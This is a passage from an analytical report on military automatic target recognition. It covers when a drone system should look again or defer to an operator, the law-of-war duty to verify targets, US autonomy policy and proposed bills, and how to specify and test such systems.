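where a is his accuracy at his best. The curve follows the Yerkes-Dodson law, a rule from early psychology that people perform best under moderate pressure. If a is 0.90, the operator is right 90 percent of the time when he receives half the objects and 76 percent of the time when he receives a fifth of them. His accuracy approaches 50 percent as his workload approaches either extreme.

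Hyun and colleagues then had a computer search for the two thresholds that gave the fewest mistakes. The team did at least as well as the machine alone at every plotted level of difficulty, though the size of the benefit depended on where the search started.

The weak point is the accuracy curve, which Hyun and colleagues assumed without testing any people. The curve makes an operator with almost nothing to do no more accurate than a coin toss, which is hard to believe of someone with plenty of time for each image. The model also assumes that the operator judges each object independently of the machine and is as accurate on hard objects as on easy ones. But the machine sends the operator the objects it has difficulty classifying, often because the image is poor, and a person will probably struggle with many of the same images.

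### A revisit before the operator

Chitalia, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A revisit-based mixed-initiative nested classification scheme for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, added a stage between the machine and the operator. When the machine is unsure about an object, this stage determines whether the drone should revisit it, since the doubt may come from noise or a poor viewing position. The aim was to reduce stress on an operator who supervises several drones. Chitalia and colleagues compared the probability of a mistake with one, two and three tiers, and reported that the third tier helped.

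On the 2011 curve, however, a revisit can help or harm depending on how busy the operator already is. Suppose there are 100 objects, and a revisit settles 30 of the ones the machine could not, with 90 percent accuracy, which is also the operator's best.

| Objects the machine can't settle | Scheme | Objects the operator judges | Operator's accuracy | Mistakes on these objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
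| 80 | Two tiers | 80 | 76% | 20 |
| 80 | Three tiers | 50 | 90% | 8 |
| 50 | Two tiers | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| 50 | Three tiers | 20 | 76% | 8 |

With 80 unsettled objects, the revisit relieves an overloaded operator and prevents more than half the mistakes. With 50, it leaves the operator with too little to do, and the model predicts more mistakes. If real operators stay accurate when work is light, the last row would also show 5 mistakes, and the revisit would save the operator 30 judgements without changing accuracy. Choosing between the two schemes therefore requires measurements of real operators.

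### A controller that sends the drone back

US Air Force researchers tried a different order, in which the operator judges first and software then decides whether the drone should look again. In *Sequential Inspection Using Loitering*, Pachter, Darbha and Chandler worked out how long a small drone should wait for the operator's answer. The drone sends an image and circles nearby. If the answer arrives within a time limit, the drone makes a second pass, and otherwise it moves on. Circling uses flight time, but a drone that flies ahead while the operator thinks has to fly the same distance back for a second look.

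In simulations by Pachter and colleagues, a drone had up to 20 objects to visit, and the operator took up to 200 units of time to answer. Underestimating the longest possible answer time led to far fewer revisits, while overestimating it did little harm. The researchers counted revisits instead of correct identifications, so their results can't show how much a second pass improves accuracy.

*Optimal Human–Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation* (2016) describes a later controller that also chooses the altitude and angle of the second pass. The controller calculates whether a second pass is worthwhile from the operator's first answer, the number of revisits left, and a table of how often the operator makes each kind of mistake under different viewing conditions.

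In the Air Force's human tests, the operator watched simulated drone video of white vans with a black letter on the side, "Y" for targets and "V" for non-targets. Each run lasted about 13 minutes and included 20 vans, half of them targets, and 12 revisits. The drone made its first passes at random altitudes, angles and speeds. On about 2,400 first passes, one operator mistook 35 percent of non-targets for targets and missed 17 percent of targets. With the controller, the system's rates were 5 and 12 percent.

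The table of mistakes lets the controller give the operator's answer more weight from some views than from others. Across 16 combinations of viewing conditions, the rate at which she mistook non-targets for targets ranged from 3 to 70 percent. Under the worst conditions, an answer of "target" could raise the probability of a target from 0.50 to 0.59 at most, even if she never missed one. Under the best, it would raise the probability to at least 0.96.

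Two other people then used the controller with the first operator's table of mistakes, and their accuracy rose by at least 14 percent. But all three operators belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the test. The test also compared random first passes with second passes from chosen viewpoints, so it may mainly show the benefit of a better view. It did not include revisits chosen at random or by the operator. Operators' confidence ratings were closely related to their accuracy, so the operators might have chosen much the same revisits as the controller.

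The time between vans had almost no effect on the first operator's accuracy. This is evidence against Hyun and colleagues' curve, though it comes from only one well-practised person and a narrow range of workloads.

### Operators who could put an image back

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let operators postpone a difficult image and return to it later. They first simulated this in *Choice Modeling of Relook Tasks for UAV Search Missions* (Bertuccelli, Pellegrino and Cummings), basing the simulation on earlier experiments. In those experiments, accuracy fell below 80 percent once an operator had searched an image for about 25 seconds. When a new target arrived every 40 seconds, the simulation predicted that postponing 80 percent of images would raise accuracy from about 80 to 90 percent. But operators would find only 42 percent of all targets, down from 62 percent,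 because they would have less time for new ones.

In *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*, Bertuccelli and Cummings then tested 36 people, who each directed six simulated drones. A new target appeared every 30 seconds on average. When a drone arrived, the participant had to find a named object, such as a helicopter pad, in an aerial photograph.

Each person completed three 20-minute sessions. In one, participants had to answer before moving on. In another, they could put an image back in the queue, and the software suggested doing so after 25 seconds. In the third, they could also put an image back, but the software did so automatically after 25 seconds.

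| Result | Had to answer | Software suggested postponing | Software postponed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 73% | 80% | 78% |
| Average search time (seconds) | 21.8 | 19.8 | 18.9 |
| Share of all targets found | 54% | 53% | 51% |

The improvements in accuracy and search time were statistically significant, but the small fall in targets found could have been due to chance. However, participants who returned to images more often found fewer targets, with a correlation of −0.71.

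The second looks were not accurate. Participants were wrong 22.7 percent of the time on a first look, 41.5 percent on a second and 63.2 percent on a third. Some of this increase must come from selection, because participants postponed the difficult images. But the drone took no new photograph, so a second look gave them no new evidence. Bertuccelli and Cummings also think that participants felt pressure to answer when an image reappeared.

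Accuracy rose mainly because participants skipped hard images, many of which they never saw again. As with Chow's rejection rule, they gave fewer but more reliable answers. Bertuccelli and Cummings suggest that letting operators skip an image without returning to it, or pass it to a colleague, may be better.

Every photograph contained a target, so the experiment could measure misses but not false alarms, which are the greater danger when an object may be civilian.

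The Air Force and MIT tests used different tasks, so their numbers are not comparable. Still, operators made fewer mistakes when the drone returned for a better view, but made many when they looked again at an old image. Requesting another look probably helps only if a sensor then collects new data.

### What each can add

The better choice depends on why the system is unsure.

| Reason for doubt | Another look | Operator with the existing image |
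|---|---|---|
| A hedge hides the part that differs | Helps if the sensor can see round it | Can only guess at the hidden part |
| The type is missing from the library | May make the system more certain of a wrong type | May recognise it or see that nothing fits |
| Both sides use the same vehicle | Helps if it shows markings | May know which units are nearby |
| The sensor has a fault | Helps if a different sensor takes it | May notice the fault, or may trust the image |
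| Civilians may be close by | May show them | May know that people live there |

People can also read some images better than software can. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The system's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Newer software may have closed that gap, but even then an operator's outside knowledge would still be useful.

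Suppose an operator remembers the radio message about friendly tanks on the road, and this lowers the probability that the vehicle behind the hedge is hostile from 0.70 to 0.20. The system then takes another look, which is right 90 percent of the time, and the result is "hostile". This raises the probability to only 0.69, which is below the 0.77 threshold from the earlier cost example. Without the message, the probability would have risen to 0.95, and the system would have declared the vehicle hostile. A camera could not have supplied the information in the message, although a transponder query might have.

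A person can also notice that the system is checking the wrong thing. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody established who was inside or where they were going. A commander who asked those questions could have had a sensor follow the vehicle for longer, if the troops nearby were not in immediate danger.

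Neither another look nor an operator helps much if both rely on the same faulty evidence as the first conclusion, as with the failed IFF system on USS Gettysburg. The system then needs a separate source of evidence, and the operator needs to know what the first conclusion was based on.

### Who should go first?

If the system looks again first, it can settle many cases without interrupting an operator, and the operator gets a better image for the rest. But extra looks can also make the system so confident in a wrong identification that it no longer refers the case to an operator. With a confidence threshold of 90 percent, the system in the earlier example would pass the armoured recovery vehicle to an operator after one look, but declare it a T-72 after five. An operator who might have caught the mistake would then not see the case.

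Treating poor matches as "unknown", as SHARP does, would reduce this risk, but not for a vehicle that closely resembles a library type.

Asking the operator first makes sense when he can answer quickly or when the next look would be slow or dangerous. In the example of the radio message, the system would still withhold its declaration even if the new look returned a result of "hostile". One such look can't change the decision, so asking the operator first would avoid the flight. But if he has to study a poor image while others wait in his queue, the drone may get a clear view before he answers.

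In a third arrangement, the operator directs the sensor. He might ask to see the turret markings or the people near the vehicle, and leave the software to find a safe route and a useful angle. This combines his knowledge of what matters with the software's information about which views tend to be reliable. With the Air Force controller, by contrast, the operator judged the images and the software determined when to return.

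Relying entirely on operators to ask for more evidence would be risky. In the MIT sessions with automatic postponement, 10 of the 36 participants never postponed an image themselves. The software could propose another look when the view is poor, and the operator could request one for any reason. None of these studies compared all three orders with the same people and images, so they can't establish which is best.

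### The duty to verify a target

The law of war affects when an attacker has to look again. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Many states take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 makes a similar presumption about places normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

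The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since July 2023 its military's Law of War Manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

Further sensing can help commanders meet these duties. If a drone can safely fly round the hedge in two minutes and nothing urgent is happening, a commander who attacks without looking first will find it hard to argue that he did everything feasible. Danger to the drone's crew or to nearby troops limits what is feasible. But as sensors become cheaper and more numerous, commanders will have fewer good reasons to act on a single doubtful image.

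Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. A sensor that stays on the target while a missile is in flight may show a family getting out of the vehicle, which an operator who approved the attack from a still image would not know about.

In the calculations in earlier sections, the worse the consequences of missing a hostile aircraft, the lower the probability needed to declare it hostile. But Article 50, which presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, sets no probability at which doubt ends, and its wording does not weaken the presumption when the attacker has more to lose. Britain adopted a narrower reading when it ratified the protocol, stating that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

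The presumption also determines what should happen when no looks remain. Berman's mission planner had to tell the operator whether to attack or move on if time expired without a classification. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the operator to hold fire.

### Why better identification does not replace judgement

Some people object, partly on legal grounds, that a machine should never make the final decision, however good its sensors. Article 57 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the earlier example of a hostile tank beside an occupied farmhouse, more looks can show how many people are inside, but not how much risk to them is acceptable.

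Just Security points out that people remain legally responsible for military operations, whether or not they use AI. But if a machine gathers its own evidence, wrongly declares a target and attacks it, investigators may struggle to establish who made the mistake.

An opposing argument is that people can exercise judgement before the mission. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a commander who sets the area, the permitted targets, the required confidence and the conditions for stopping. The essay questions whether another person has to click "approve" in the last second, perhaps after 18 hours awake and with no time for an independent check. According to the essay, final approval will sometimes be essential, but it can become a formality.

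This is a good argument against token approval, but a weaker one against human approval in general. Limits set in advance work best when the commander can foresee the situation. If a bus breaks down beside the target, an attack may still be within those limits, although a person watching would probably want to wait. Live judgement is therefore needed most where civilians move about unpredictably, and less where a ship is defending itself against missiles over open sea.

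### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on this question is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

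This policy does not require a person to approve every target. But a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A weapon could therefore look again within those limits but could not extend them on its own.

ARI, an advocacy group that lobbies Congress on AI, objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the directive doesn't define its phrase about human judgement. It also points out that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

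*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. That change could bring many target recognition systems under the directive.

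### Verification at machine speed

The war with Iran in 2026 made the speed of verification a political issue. Just Security cites reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. At that rate, about one target every 86 seconds, seven analysts would have to be working at all times if each target took one analyst ten minutes, and 21 if it took half an hour. The rate alone doesn't prove that the checks were careless, especially as planners may have prepared some targets earlier. To judge the checks, we would need to know how many people did them, what evidence they had, and whether they could delay a strike.

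A strike hit a school in Minab during the same period, though nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error. According to Just Security, reports indicate that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, although the Pentagon had not published the results of its investigation. A recent image can correct outdated intelligence, but only if someone is required to obtain it before the strike.

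Vice President J.D. Vance told Air Force Academy graduates in May that military personnel must keep the final say on targeting decisions that use AI, Defense Daily reported. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In a separate appeal that ARI published, advocates asked for operators to have enough time and information for genuine judgement.

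One proposal in Congress, a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would send uncertain or unusual AI outputs to a person for additional review. The bill would in effect legally require operator deferral, so it would miss cases in which the system is confidently wrong. It would also help little if the reviewer received only the image that caused the doubt.

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled system. For the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target with a second source or with data not generated solely by AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) notes that the bill would put human oversight into federal law instead of leaving it to Pentagon policy.

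The House bill would require both a person and further evidence, but its wording would allow a weak check. A new label from the same software would not be enough, but a photograph from another drone probably would be, even if software chose the viewpoint, because a camera produced the data. An operator might also satisfy the rule by looking at the original photograph, which AI did not generate either. The operator would then repeat any error that came from the photograph itself. A stricter rule could require evidence from a different sensor or a later time whenever feasible.

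The bill exempts missile defence systems, for which a delay of seconds may be fatal. The exemption would probably cover Patriot batteries and the Aegis system on USS Gettysburg, so the second-source rule would not apply to the kinds of weapon that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and 2024.

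## How can a system that looks again be specified and tested?

A law or a contract can require a second source, as the House bill would, but somebody still has to decide how good the check must be. Requiring a certain accuracy works badly for a system that looks again, because the system can raise its accuracy by taking longer, flying closer or refusing to identify the hard cases.

### Accuracy bought with time

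In the earlier example of Wald's test, the system cut its error rate from 10 percent to 1.2 percent without any improvement to the recogniser. It did this by looking until one kind of report outnumbered the other by two, which took 2.4 looks on average.

The average decision time is also misleading. This system stops after two looks for 82 percent of objects, but needs six or more for about one in 30. At 30 seconds a look, the average is 73 seconds, but a crew with 80 seconds to decide would still have no answer for 18 percent of objects.

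Refusals can make a system look better than it is in the same way. If it names 40 vehicles out of 100 and gets 38 right, it is 95 percent accurate on those it names but has correctly identified only 38 percent of the total. On a road where 95 percent of the traffic is civilian, software that labels everything "civilian" is 95 percent accurate but useless, because it misidentifies every vehicle that isn't civilian.

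The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes measures of performance, which describe an AI component, from measures of effectiveness, which describe the whole system on a mission. The recogniser's accuracy on a set of images is a measure of performance. A buyer needs to specify how many vehicles the drone should correctly identify before they drive away, which is a measure of effectiveness.

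### A sample requirement

According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. One example is a robot arm that must not touch any object but must grasp a tool. "Look until certain" and "stay undetected" conflict similarly, unless the requirement sets limits on both.

The table shows what a requirement might contain for a drone with a visible-light camera, an infrared camera and a laser rangefinder. All the numbers are invented.

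| Item | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles declared hostile | At most 0.5% |
| Friendly vehicles declared hostile | At most 0.5% |
| Hostile vehicles declared friendly or civilian | At most 3% |
| Vehicles outside the library given a library type | At most 5% |
| Library vehicles declared within two minutes of detection | At least 80% |
| Looks per object | Median 2, 95th percentile 4, never more than 6 |
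| Time per object | 95th percentile 3 minutes, never more than 5 |
| Laser pulses per object | Never more than 2 |
| When any limit on looks or time is reached | Label the object "unknown", do not engage, and send an operator the images and a list of the looks taken |
| When the infrared camera is unavailable | Tell the operator and keep the same error limits, but the share declared within two minutes may fall to 50% |

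A system that never declared anything would satisfy every error limit, so the table also sets a minimum share of declarations. Civilian and friendly vehicles have separate limits because good results on friendly tanks could otherwise hide bad ones on buses.

The error rate depends on what the system does when it reaches its limit on looks. Suppose the system in the Wald example must stop after four looks. About 3 percent of objects will then have two reports on each side. If the system has to guess, the overall error rate rises from 1.2 to 2.8 percent. If it returns "unknown" for these objects, the error rate stays at 1.2 percent.

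The requirement also has to define what counts as a look. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that one rock on video can produce 30 false alarms a second, and that testers must agree whether to count these as one false alarm or 30. If every video frame counted as a look, the drone would use up its six looks in a fifth of a second.

The requirement should also state the expected mix of hostile and non-hostile vehicles. A system that wrongly declares 0.5 percent of non-hostile vehicles hostile, and correctly identifies 80 percent of hostile ones, meets the requirement. But if there are 99 non-hostile vehicles for each hostile one, 38 percent of its "hostile" labels are wrong. Testers can calculate this figure for several plausible mixes.

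### Limits instead of prices

The decision rules in earlier sections need a number for how bad each kind of mistake is. Laine and Bauer (2008), in *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*, avoid using these numbers because they are hard to estimate. Instead, the commander sets limits on errors, and their method searches for the best system that stays within them.

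Kim (2008), in *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques*, sets out the mathematics. If x stands for a complete set of design choices, the aim is to

maximise P_TP(x) / E[time(x)]

where P_TP is the probability of a correct target declaration and E[time] is the average time taken. The design choices are which sensors to use, how to combine their reports, how many looks to require before a declaration, and where to put the thresholds. Some thresholds trade missed targets against false ones, and others determine when the system refuses to answer.

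The framework divides hostile vehicles into the "target of the day", which the commander most wants to find, and all others. Confusing those two groups is a non-critical error. A critical error confuses hostile vehicles with friendly or neutral ones, and its rate is

[P("hostile" and truly friendly) + P("friendly" and truly hostile)] / P(any declaration)

where "friendly" includes neutral. The commander sets a maximum for critical errors, for non-critical errors and for non-declarations. Further constraints cover the available sensors, the choice of one fusion rule and the minimum number of looks.

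Suppose one design takes a single ten-second look and correctly declares 60 percent of targets, with a critical error rate of 4 percent. Another takes three such looks and correctly declares 90 percent, with a critical error rate of 1 percent. The first scores 0.06 correct declarations per second and the second 0.03, so the first ranks higher on the objective. A 2 percent limit on critical errors would rule it out, and in this framework only the limits can make a system more cautious.

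Laine and Bauer's example combined two channels of polarised radar data (recordings that differ in the direction the radio waves vibrate) on ten ground targets. They optimised two ways of combining the channels, simple logical rules and a neural network, and found that each was preferable under different conditions. In the dissertation behind the paper, *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, Laine (2005) reports that performance depended on the number of required looks, the mix of targets, the permitted share of refusals and the error limits.

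Laine also used the percentage of threshold settings that met every limit as a sign of robustness. Albrecht's *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets* (2005) extended the framework to sequences of looks and to vehicles outside the library. In some cases, a classifier that modelled the sequence met the limits at 25 percent of settings, compared with 1 percent for template matching. A system that meets its limits at only 1 percent of settings could probably drift outside them after a small change in conditions.

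The framework suits look-again systems because time is part of the objective, but I would not copy its limits unchanged into a contract.

The single limit on critical errors combines two different mistakes. Suppose the system makes declarations on 100 vehicles, of which 80 are actually hostile and 20 are friendly. A 2 percent limit allows two critical errors, and both could be friendly vehicles declared hostile, which is a tenth of the friendly ones. Average time also hides the slow cases, and the constraints Kim lists include a minimum number of looks but no maximum.

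Limits also imply trade-offs, even if nobody states them. If allowing 2 percent critical errors instead of 1 would let the system find five more targets an hour, a commander who insists on 1 percent has judged that those targets aren't worth the extra errors. Working out that trade-off is a useful check on limits that somebody chose because they were round numbers.

Kim's simulation does not support using a single accuracy figure. The settings with the highest accuracy typically also had the lowest cost, but Kim varied only the thresholds, so the simulated system could not raise its accuracy by taking extra looks.

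### Why recordings are not enough

Engineers can test an ordinary recogniser by recording images once and running every new version on them. A recorded set is not enough for a system that chooses its own observations, because the system will eventually request an image that isn't in the set.

Recorded flights are hard to use for testing software that chooses its own viewpoints. Suppose a drone photographed a vehicle from the south and then from three of seven other positions. A new version of the software, also starting in the south, could choose any of 210 sequences of three more positions, but the recording contains only one. Testers could substitute the nearest available image, but then a good choice and a bad one may get the same result. They could limit the software to the recorded positions, but that removes most of the decision they want to test. They could keep only the cases where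 the old and new choices agree, but that can bias the result, for example if the old system flew round only the difficult vehicles.

Having the drone pick its three positions at random during recording removes that bias, because the runs that happen to match the new software's choices are then a fair sample of the runs it would have produced. But only about 48 of 10,000 recorded runs would match.

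### Dense collections, simulation and live trials

Testers can instead photograph each vehicle from every position the system might choose, as with the turntable images used in the sonar study. Taking images every 5 degrees, at three heights and three distances with two sensors, requires 1,296 images per vehicle for just one scene in one kind of weather. *Definitions and Performance Measures* says data collection is often the main cost of developing a recognition system, since it can involve flight hours, a rented test site, and foreign vehicles with paid drivers.

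A dense collection is the best way to find out whether choosing the view helps. Testers can compare the system with a fixed circle, a random order of views and a single look on the same vehicles, using error rates after equal numbers of looks or equal flying time. Several of the studies described earlier lacked such baselines. A dense collection does not, however, include vehicles that drive away or react to the drone, or cases where the tracker confuses one vehicle with another.

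Simulation can include movement and reactions, and can cover far more cases. The guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and examine trillions of scenarios. They have to simplify to do this, whereas the most realistic tests are slow, expensive and few. For a system that looks again, the most dangerous simplification is to draw each look's error at random, as Dunkel and Thompson did in their simulations.

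Live trials show how long a second pass takes, whether the camera finds the right vehicle again, and how wind and vibration affect the images, but they can't supply enough cases to verify low error rates. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system declares fewer than 0.5 percent of civilian vehicles hostile, testers need about 600 independent encounters without a single error. At 20 a day, that takes a month for one class of vehicle in one set of conditions. Six hundred passes over the same ten trucks would not count as independent encounters, because a system that misidentifies a truck once may do so every time. Drivers in an exercise also can't show how a real enemy would react.

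The guidebook recommends using cheap tests to choose which expensive tests to run. Testers first run large batches of simulations to find where the system begins to fail, then run realistic tests near that boundary, because cases that are certain to succeed or fail provide little evidence. If the simulated and realistic results disagree, the simulation is usually at fault, and testers fix it before repeating the cycle. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, likewise wants live data to validate and update digital models.

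### Testing the whole loop

The guidebook models an autonomous system as a loop that observes, interprets, decides and acts. It lists the behaviours that control the system's own observation as hard to test. Delay, noise or miscalibration in one part of the loop can grow as it passes through the others, and tests that give each part ideal inputs can overestimate how well the system performs.

A new recogniser that is more accurate on stored images but overconfident could make the whole system worse by causing it to stop looking too soon. Testers therefore need to retest the whole system after changing the recogniser, even if the software that chooses the views is the same.

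They also need the system to log, for each look, its belief beforehand, the options it considered, the benefit it predicted and what the look revealed. If it predicted that second looks would settle 60 percent of cases but they settled 35 percent, it is basing its choices on bad estimates, even if its final accuracy is acceptable.

The limits need to hold even if the planning software fails. The guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a separate onboard monitor can block an unsafe action. Such a monitor could track looks, time and transmissions and block any action that would exceed the limits.

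### Faults, missing sensors and adversaries

*Definitions and Performance Measures* cites dead bugs on an infrared camera's window as something unrealistic test data leave out. A smeared window is a good test of a system that looks again because the smear affects every image. Testers can also give the system a wrong heading or a misaligned camera and check its confidence after one look, two looks and so on. If the labels it reports with 95 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time after one look but only 80 percent after five, it is counting the same error repeatedly. *Markov Sequential Pattern Recognition* (Koch, Haschke and Malone, 2004) addresses unknown types and dependence between looks within Wald's sequential test. Testers should check a recogniser of that kind in the same way.

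A reasonable first test of how the system handles unknown types is to leave each vehicle out of the library in turn, as in the SHARP experiments. But engineers who know all the vehicles may tune the system to reject the ones left out. An independent team should therefore keep some types secret and replace them after a few tests, since developers can learn from repeated scores even if they never see the images.

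Tests should include sensor failures that are reported, such as a camera signalling a fault, to check the fallback plan. They should also include silent failures, such as a camera that keeps sending an old image, to check whether the system detects them. The IFF system on USS Gettysburg failed silently, so the crew didn't know it had stopped working.

A test of the fallback also has to include the operator, who could fall behind even while the drone meets its specification. Under the sample requirement, a drone that finds 50 library vehicles an hour may leave up to 10 undeclared after two minutes, or up to 25 without the infrared camera. If all of those cases reach one operator and each takes two minutes, losing the camera increases the operator's work from 20 minutes an hour to 50.

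An adversary who knows that an uncertain identification triggers another look can try to cause uncertainty to waste the sensor's time or draw the drone closer. Testers can include objects that stay ambiguous from every side and measure how much they delay the identification of everything else. With a limit of six looks at 30 seconds each, ten such objects could occupy the drone for half an hour. The requirement therefore needs a limit on repeat looks for the whole mission as well as for each object. The error limits should stay the same when the drone reaches the mission limit, because some of the ambiguous objects may be civilian vehicles.
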